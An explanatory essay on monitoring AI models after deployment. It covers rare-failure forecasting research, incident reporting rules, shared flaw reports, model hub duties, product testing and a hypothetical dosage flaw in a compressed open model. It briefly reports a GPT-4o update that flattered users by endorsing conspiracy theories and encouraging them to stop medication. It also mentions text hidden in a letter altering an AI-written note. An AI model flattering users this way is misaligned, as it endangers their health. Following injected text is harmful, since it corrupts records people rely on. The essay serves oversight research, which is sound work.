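A developer would rather learn about a rare failure without waiting for 300 of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a way to do this from a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability of a bad answer instead of recording only whether one occurred. A prompt that has never produced a bad answer might still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend the line to a much larger number of prompts.

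If Q(n) is the probability of a bad answer for the riskiest prompt in n, the forecast assumes that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fitted line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ten times as many prompts reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor twice more gives about 1.8 for 100,000 prompts, or a chance of roughly 1 in 60. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would then be fairly easy to trigger in use.

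Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A tenfold error is large, but the forecast can still be useful to a developer who would otherwise see only a test with no failures. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring all harmful answers would have taken far more computation.

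*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two assumptions on which the forecast depends. The highest scores must keep following the line far beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test of 900 prompts will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the safer prompts.

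Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on 11 open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size.

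This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use the method on small models, but the test was hard. The forecasts came from only 44 prompts, while Jones and colleagues had used at least 100, and the factors describe the worst deployment size for each model. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, their forecasts were too high on average for four of five risk scores.

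Angell and colleagues got better results with the same general approach. They used the estimated risks of 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. That largely guaranteed a representative test, which a developer facing unknown users can't count on.

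Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models to fail more predictably. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. In their first attempt with real prompts, the models' replies degenerated mostly into asterisks. A gentler version left the models answering normally and reduced the error about threefold.

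It is easier to measure how often a known failure occurs on known prompts. Reichherzer and colleagues compared a model before and after the fine-tuning that made a failure rare. They reversed and exaggerated the change until the failure was common, measured its rate there, and used the result to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled answers per measurement, they estimated rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. On the harder programming tasks, one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Pernice and Aranguri had earlier used a similar method on Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

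This method suits open-weight models, because a company that fine-tunes one has both the original and the fine-tuned version on its own machines and can read the probability of every token, which customers of hosted models usually can't do. But the evidence so far comes from short pieces of code, where a program can check whether an answer is wrong. The maker of a talking bear could perhaps estimate how often it would tell a child where to find knives, but only after someone had thought to test for that.

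## Which proposals would extend monitoring, and what would each one detect?

Developers can test only for failures they have thought of, so someone has to find the others while people are using the system. In a study for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Rao and colleagues collected the reasons this is hard. They drew on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring. The table adds invented examples from a hospital that uses AI to write up appointments.

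| Category | Question | What the hospital might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether drug names are still right |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Whether it runs during the night shift |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and of high quality? | Whether doctors read the notes before signing |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Whether text hidden in a letter can alter a note |
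| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether the required logs exist |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Whether patients do better |

Workshop participants often couldn't see what they needed to monitor, and they had few ways of sharing what they found. A developer doesn't learn how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds. The deployer may have promised its customers to keep their logs private. One participant was unsure whether to report a model's bad behaviour to the same place as an ordinary security hole. Employers also can't see which AI tools their staff use on personal devices. The study describes these problems without recommending a solution, and it is most relevant to frontier systems, but the problems are probably worse for a model that runs on strangers' computers.

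### Usage statistics

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments connect information about which products and industries use a model, what people do with those products, and what harm results. If officials knew that most large employers ranked applicants with the same two models, a few discrimination complaints against one employer would be a reason to check the others.

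Britain's statistics office already receives aggregate figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Companies that host AI models could similarly report how much each industry uses them, though they may consider those figures commercially sensitive. Stein and colleagues accept that the data would be hard to collect from small firms and individuals who run open-weight models on their own machines.

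A survey could supply some of the exposure data that incident counts lack. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI. Suppose it also asked 10,000 randomly chosen firms which downloaded models they run, and 1 per cent named a particular model. The true share would very probably be between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. However, many firms wouldn't know the answer, and the survey wouldn't measure failures.

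### Reporting by severity instead of model size

A law could require companies to report incidents based on the harm done, however little compute went into the model. The EU's rules for high-risk uses work this way, but few other places have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on serious-incident reporting, of which 27 are provisions that require or recommend reporting and 78 record that a rule is missing. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two on serious-incident reporting.

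A serious incident is hard to define in a way that companies can apply. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" has no measurable limit that a developer could check. California's limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear, but they leave out a security breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU's rules for reporting technology failures in finance fall between the two, with several measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients, 10 per cent of users, or a disruption lasting over 24 hours. Limits like these would suit a small model in a popular product if the company can count the people affected.

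Other proposals would drop the severity limit. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests extending the EU's reporting duty to incidents of every kind, with deadlines from 24 hours for the worst to 15 days for the mildest. This could reveal harm that looks trivial in each case but is large in total. It would also create a lot of paperwork for companies and the officials who read the reports, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes. A small firm whose tool makes a hundred minor errors a day can't reasonably file a report for each one. It could instead send a monthly count of each type of error and file individual reports only for serious cases and dangerous near misses.

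Companies may also hide incidents for fear of punishment or of revealing trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation, where the law combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes names and avoids punishing people who report honestly. The same approach could work for AI, but a duty to report would still miss most harm that nobody recognises. Unlike pilots and engineers, who know when they have had a near miss, job applicants usually don't know when an AI system has wrongly rejected them.

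Even a good report may be hard to connect with reports about other products. The European Commission's template identifies the product by its database entry, serial number and software version. Adding the base model's name and compression format would take little effort and would let an authority notice when several unrelated products had the same fault.

### Duties that start with users or sectors

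China has begun to tie safety duties to the number of users. Its measures on AI services that simulate a human personality took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must assess the service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages, their time spent on the service, and how the provider handles complaints and responds to users in distress. App stores must check that the provider has done the assessment.

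These duties apply whatever the model's size and should reveal weak safeguards in popular services. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, so the same model could give bad advice in an office app without triggering an assessment. The largest fine is about $30,000, which may not deter a big company. The measures probably don't reach providers based abroad.

A regulator can set a threshold only on something it can measure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says of thresholds in general. A user threshold could apply to Google's compact model, because Google knows roughly how many phones have it, but nobody knows how many people use a model they can download as a file. For a talking teddy bear, a rule covering all AI products for children would work better than a user threshold, because the toy can do harm long before it has 100,000 owners.

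Sector rules weigh more heavily on small companies, since a start-up may need the same assessment as a large company. The California report recommends obligations in proportion to the risk, and mentions an American labour law that exempts businesses with revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping. A similar exemption would be reasonable for a recipe app but a mistake for a tool that screens patients, because the harm depends on the number of patients and not on the company's revenue.

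Requiring phones to report on AI use would raise an obvious privacy objection, since many people use AI on their own devices precisely because nobody is watching. A manufacturer could learn some totals without learning about any individual. Suppose each phone's owner agrees to take part, and the phone is asked whether its AI model blocked an answer this week. The phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. If p is the true share of phones with a blocked answer, the expected share of yes answers is

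share of yes answers = p ÷ 2 + 1/4

If 26 per cent of a million phones report yes, the true share, p, is about 2 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. A yes from any one phone doesn't prove anything about its owner. The method would show whether blocked answers jumped after an update, but it couldn't detect a fault that affects one phone in 100,000. It also can't count wrong answers that the phone doesn't detect.

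### One report for many products

Someone who finds a flaw in a shared model currently has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four accepted reports only about their own company's products, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

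A single form, built in consultation with 49 experts at 32 organisations, can send a flaw report to many recipients at once. It has six required questions and up to 30 in total. If the reporter names a model, the system suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. The system doesn't store the report, which protects the reporter and avoids creating a central list of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which Meta could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

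A demonstration of FLARE-AI is online, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. For small models, the most important case is a flaw that passes from a base model to its derivatives, which they leave for future work. A report tagged with the base model would reach its developer but not the hundreds of people who have fine-tuned the model. Small developers may also struggle to connect their systems to the form.

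FLARE-AI delivers individual reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling them as well. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience, and the organisation running the scheme would look for patterns and agree in advance how to respond to them. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works like this. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity could run the scheme.

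Users' reports can reveal faults that a developer has missed. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, users complained online that ChatGPT had begun to endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI, which had not identified the problem beforehand, reversed the update about a week later. That fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts, but Dai and colleagues point out that many serious flaws affect few people and wouldn't go viral. They know of no public reporting scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

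Automated checks can't replace reports from people, even when a company hosts the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. For a model running on a laptop, the share would presumably be close to 100 per cent.

Reports also create privacy problems, because a rare illness, a small town and a date could together identify a patient. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing free text with categories that are each broad enough to contain many reports. But a category such as "wrong dose" doesn't show whether the same drug was involved every time. A scheme could publish the broad categories and give the details only to its investigators.

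### What hubs could record and do

Model hubs are the last point at which a single organisation handles an open-weight model. A law could require them to record each model's declared parent, check the declaration, keep download logs for a fixed time, answer complaints by a deadline, and warn people who downloaded a faulty file. Fingerprinting already lets hubs check parentage with little effort. Hubs could easily warn people whose email addresses they have, but many downloads don't require an account.

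Hubs now check much less than this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only hub in its comparison with active, documented security checks. These scan for malicious code and leaked passwords, and a file that passes gets a "Safe" label. The label does not mean that the model will refuse to help someone build a weapon. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports to find harmful content, according to *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful purposes. Many such models have no meaningful description, so users have little to report.

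Searching model hubs for suspicious words helps somewhat. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image models, for terms associated with sexual abuse imagery and found over 29,000 matching models. The terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl", so a match is only a reason to check the model. A moderator who spent two minutes on each model would need almost 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

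The main objection is that stricter hubs would drive people elsewhere. *Monet* found this already happening. Two sites, CivArchive and SeaArt, copy and redistribute models from several hubs, including models that may break the hubs' rules. CivArchive publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models moves the danger somewhere less visible. It proposes making commercial distributors legally responsible for foreseeable harm instead.

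But CivArchive keeps its copies in a few Hugging Face repositories, so a duty on Hugging Face would also cover much of the archive. Determined offenders could move to another host, but a hospital or toy maker has no reason to follow them, so a warning on the main hubs would still reach many of the people who would act on it.

Governments have more power over hosted models than over published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Nobody can switch off published weights worldwide, whichever country the developer or hub is in.

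Duties placed on hubs also have to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. Outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, researchers can study how it works, and a clinic can use it without sending patients' records to anyone. Keeping better records at the hub wouldn't interfere with these benefits. Requiring every copy to report its use to the developer would take away the clinic's privacy, and a skilled person intent on misuse could remove the reporting code anyway.

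### Buying products and sampling derivatives

A regulator can find out what a toy tells children without the company's logs by buying the toy and testing it, as the consumer group PIRG did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that in the EU, national market surveillance authorities would generally do this testing. European law already lets them buy samples under a false identity and take the samples apart.

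Buying the products costs little compared with paying people to test them. Fifty toys at $99 each would cost about $5,000, but somebody has to design the test conversations, hold them and judge the replies. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which deals with a different requirement of the AI Act, contrasts checklists with experiments on how people actually use a system. The experiments are more informative but need much more expertise, so a regulator with little money will probably choose the checklist.

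Product testing is good at finding common failures. A test of 300 conversations would very probably reveal a dangerous answer that a toy gives in 1 per cent of conversations, but almost certainly miss one that it gives in one of every 100,000. A regulator would also have to buy new samples or retest old ones after updates.

Testing published derivatives is similar but cheaper, since the files are free, and it doesn't require the publisher's cooperation. A government institute could pick 400 derivatives at random every few months, run each on the same harmful and harmless prompts, and compare it with its parent model. If 10 per cent had lost much of their safety training, the institute's estimate of that share would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. With 400 prompts per model, the institute would have to collect 160,000 answers. One data-centre chip could perhaps generate them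 in a day if the models had around 8 billion parameters. Checking a sample of the verdicts on those answers by hand would take longer.

A random sample of derivatives could give every model page an equal chance of selection or weight pages by downloads. Equal chances would fill the sample with models that hardly anyone uses. Weighting by downloads would better reflect what people run, though download counts are only a rough guide. Either method would improve on the hand-picked audits done so far, which can't show how common a problem is. Random selection would also find models with no description, which keyword searches miss. It couldn't reach derivatives that companies keep private, which may include many of the ones in commercial products.

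### Indirect signals for developers who can't see use

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests where else developers of open-weight models can look for evidence of misuse. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. A developer could study abuse of comparable hosted models and assume that people misuse downloaded ones in similar ways. It could also monitor derivatives on public hubs, and work with other organisations to share early warnings and respond to incidents.

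If a hosted model's logs reveal a new trick for writing fraudulent invoices, developers of similar open models could test for it. But people who use hosted models may not be typical of those who use open ones. Offenders who make child abuse images tend to avoid hosted services, so the logs will contain the least evidence of some of the worst misuse. Tse and colleagues say that indirect signals don't close the visibility gap.

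The framework also recommends releasing risky models in stages, which lets developers observe some use before they can no longer monitor it. For example, Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Releasing in stages takes the developer some extra time, and users have to wait for the benefits of open weights.

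All of these measures are for open-weight models near the frontier. For releases well below it, Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures, such as simpler evaluations and industry self-governance. This is sensible for catastrophic misuse, because an old 8-billion-parameter model adds little to that risk. It is less suitable for ordinary failures, because a fault in a modest model can affect all of the thousands of products that use it.

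Cloud companies could also monitor customers who run open models on rented servers. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) discuss checking customers' identities, scanning some activity for dangerous content and looking for unusual computing patterns. They think these methods would work best together. An unusual pattern alone might come from a legitimate experiment, but combined with a warning about content it could justify a closer look. However, customers often have a legal or contractual right to privacy, and small models may use too little computing to stand out. Such monitoring would also miss models run on laptops and phones, and nobody has investigated in depth whether it is feasible.

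The table compares the proposals. The costs are rough judgements, since almost no one has published a budget for any of them.

| Proposal | Who acts, with what data | Would detect | Would miss | Main cost | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics | Statistics offices; surveys and hosts' totals | How widely firms use a model | Failures; private use | Survey staff; commercial secrecy | Yes, for business use of AI in general |
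| Reporting by severity | Providers and deployers; accounts of harm | Serious harm that someone links to AI | Unrecognised or diffuse harm | Filing and reading reports | Yes, for medical devices |
| User or sector triggers | Operators; user numbers and safety assessments | Weak safeguards in popular or sensitive services | Downloaded models; excluded uses | An assessment for each service | Yes, for companion services in China |
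| Shared flaw reports | Users and deployers; model name and version | One flaw in several products | Errors nobody notices | Sorting reports; linking systems | Demonstration only for AI; pooling is routine for vaccines |
| Hub duties | Hubs; parentage, complaints, download logs | Known faulty files and their relatives | Private copies; other sites | Moderators | Malware scans and user complaints |
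| Product testing | Regulators; purchased products | Common failures that testers look for | Rare failures; later changes | Skilled staff | Yes, by consumer groups |
| Sampling derivatives | Public institutes; published model files | Common losses of safety training | Private derivatives; untested faults | Checking verdicts by hand | Small, hand-picked audits |
| Indirect signals | Open-weight developers; hosted logs and public derivatives | New types of misuse | Most use on private machines | Arrangements for sharing | Partly |
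| Cloud checks | Cloud companies; customers and computing patterns | Some misuse on rented servers | Laptops and phones | Loss of privacy | Feasibility uncertain |

### Protecting people instead of watching systems

If monitoring will always miss private use, it may be better to spend the money on making society harder to harm. Goemans and colleagues call this societal resilience and present it as a complement to monitoring. One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The manufacturer can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer designed the sequence with a frontier model, a small biological tool or a textbook.

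The same approach works against many harms from small systems. A bank that phones a customer back on a known number before making a large transfer can stop a fraud that relies on a cloned voice. The bank doesn't need to read anyone's prompts or know which model cloned the voice. Fixing basic security holes would have prevented nearly all the AI-driven attacks that Britain's cybersecurity agency saw this autumn. These defences don't burden small AI developers, and they still work if a developer moves abroad.

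Open models can also help, because defenders can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own equipment, as Tse and colleagues note. Their framework treats society's resilience as part of the decision to release a model, since a well-defended society can tolerate models with more dangerous abilities. However, they recommend an overall judgement and give no formula for measuring resilience, so a developer keen to release a model could easily overestimate how resilient society is.

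Resilience offers less protection against harm that involves no attack. A rejected applicant can't defend against an unfair score without knowing about it, and media literacy won't help someone whose watch fails to warn of high blood pressure. Resilience can also depend on some monitoring of harm, if not of the models. The bank will probably introduce its phone call only after learning that cloned voices are costing its customers money.

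### One flaw in a popular small model

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model called Plover, with 8 billion parameters, and most people download a 4-bit copy made by someone else. Compression has introduced a flaw that the original model doesn't have. When the copy summarises a medical note that gives a dose in micrograms, it writes milligrams instead once in every 200 summaries, which makes the dose a thousand times too high.

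Hospitals, clinics and doctors with laptops use the copy, through various products, to summarise 2,000 such notes a day. The copy therefore makes about ten of these errors a day, three of them at one hospital group. Suppose staff notice and report 5 per cent of the errors, each organisation investigates after receiving three similar reports, and one error in 1,000 seriously injures a patient.

Tests of the copy could catch the flaw before anyone used it. If testers had it summarise 600 notes containing microgram doses, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. But an institute sampling derivatives would mainly test whether they refuse harmful requests, and the copy would pass. Even a regulator testing medical products might use ordinary notes. If only one in 20 of those mentioned micrograms, the regulator would need 12,000 notes to have the same chance of seeing an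 error.

If nobody tests for the flaw, a shared reporting system would probably find it first. It takes an average of 60 errors to produce three reports, so a system that pooled every report about Plover would receive three in about six days. The hospital group would take about 20 days on its own, and a small clinic with one error a month would take five years.

This depends on the reports naming the model. If only half did, the shared system would take 12 days. If fewer than 30 per cent did, the hospital group would be faster, because it at least knows its reports concern the same product. Listing the base model on the product's label or in its settings might therefore help more than a longer reporting form.

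Detection would take much longer under a duty to report only serious harm. On average, the first serious injury would come after about 100 days and 1,000 errors, and the company might then have 15 days to report it. If the duty also covered near misses, detection could be almost as fast as with the shared system, provided someone combined the reports by model.

The other proposals would probably miss the flaw. Plover's developer could search the logs of its own hosted version, but that version runs the original model, which doesn't have the flaw. A cloud company would see nothing unusual in the medical summaries. China's rules on companion services exclude work assistants. Usage statistics would show how many clinics might be affected, but only after someone had found the flaw.

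The hub can then put a warning on the faulty copy and any related models, and the person who made the copy can publish a corrected version.

Prescribing software that rejects impossible doses could prevent most of the injuries from the first day onward, even if nobody knew that Plover was causing them. If the software corrected the doses silently, it would also remove the evidence, and the flaw could survive in products without this protection. If it recorded each rejected dose and the program that wrote the note, the hospital group would have about three records by the end of the first day.
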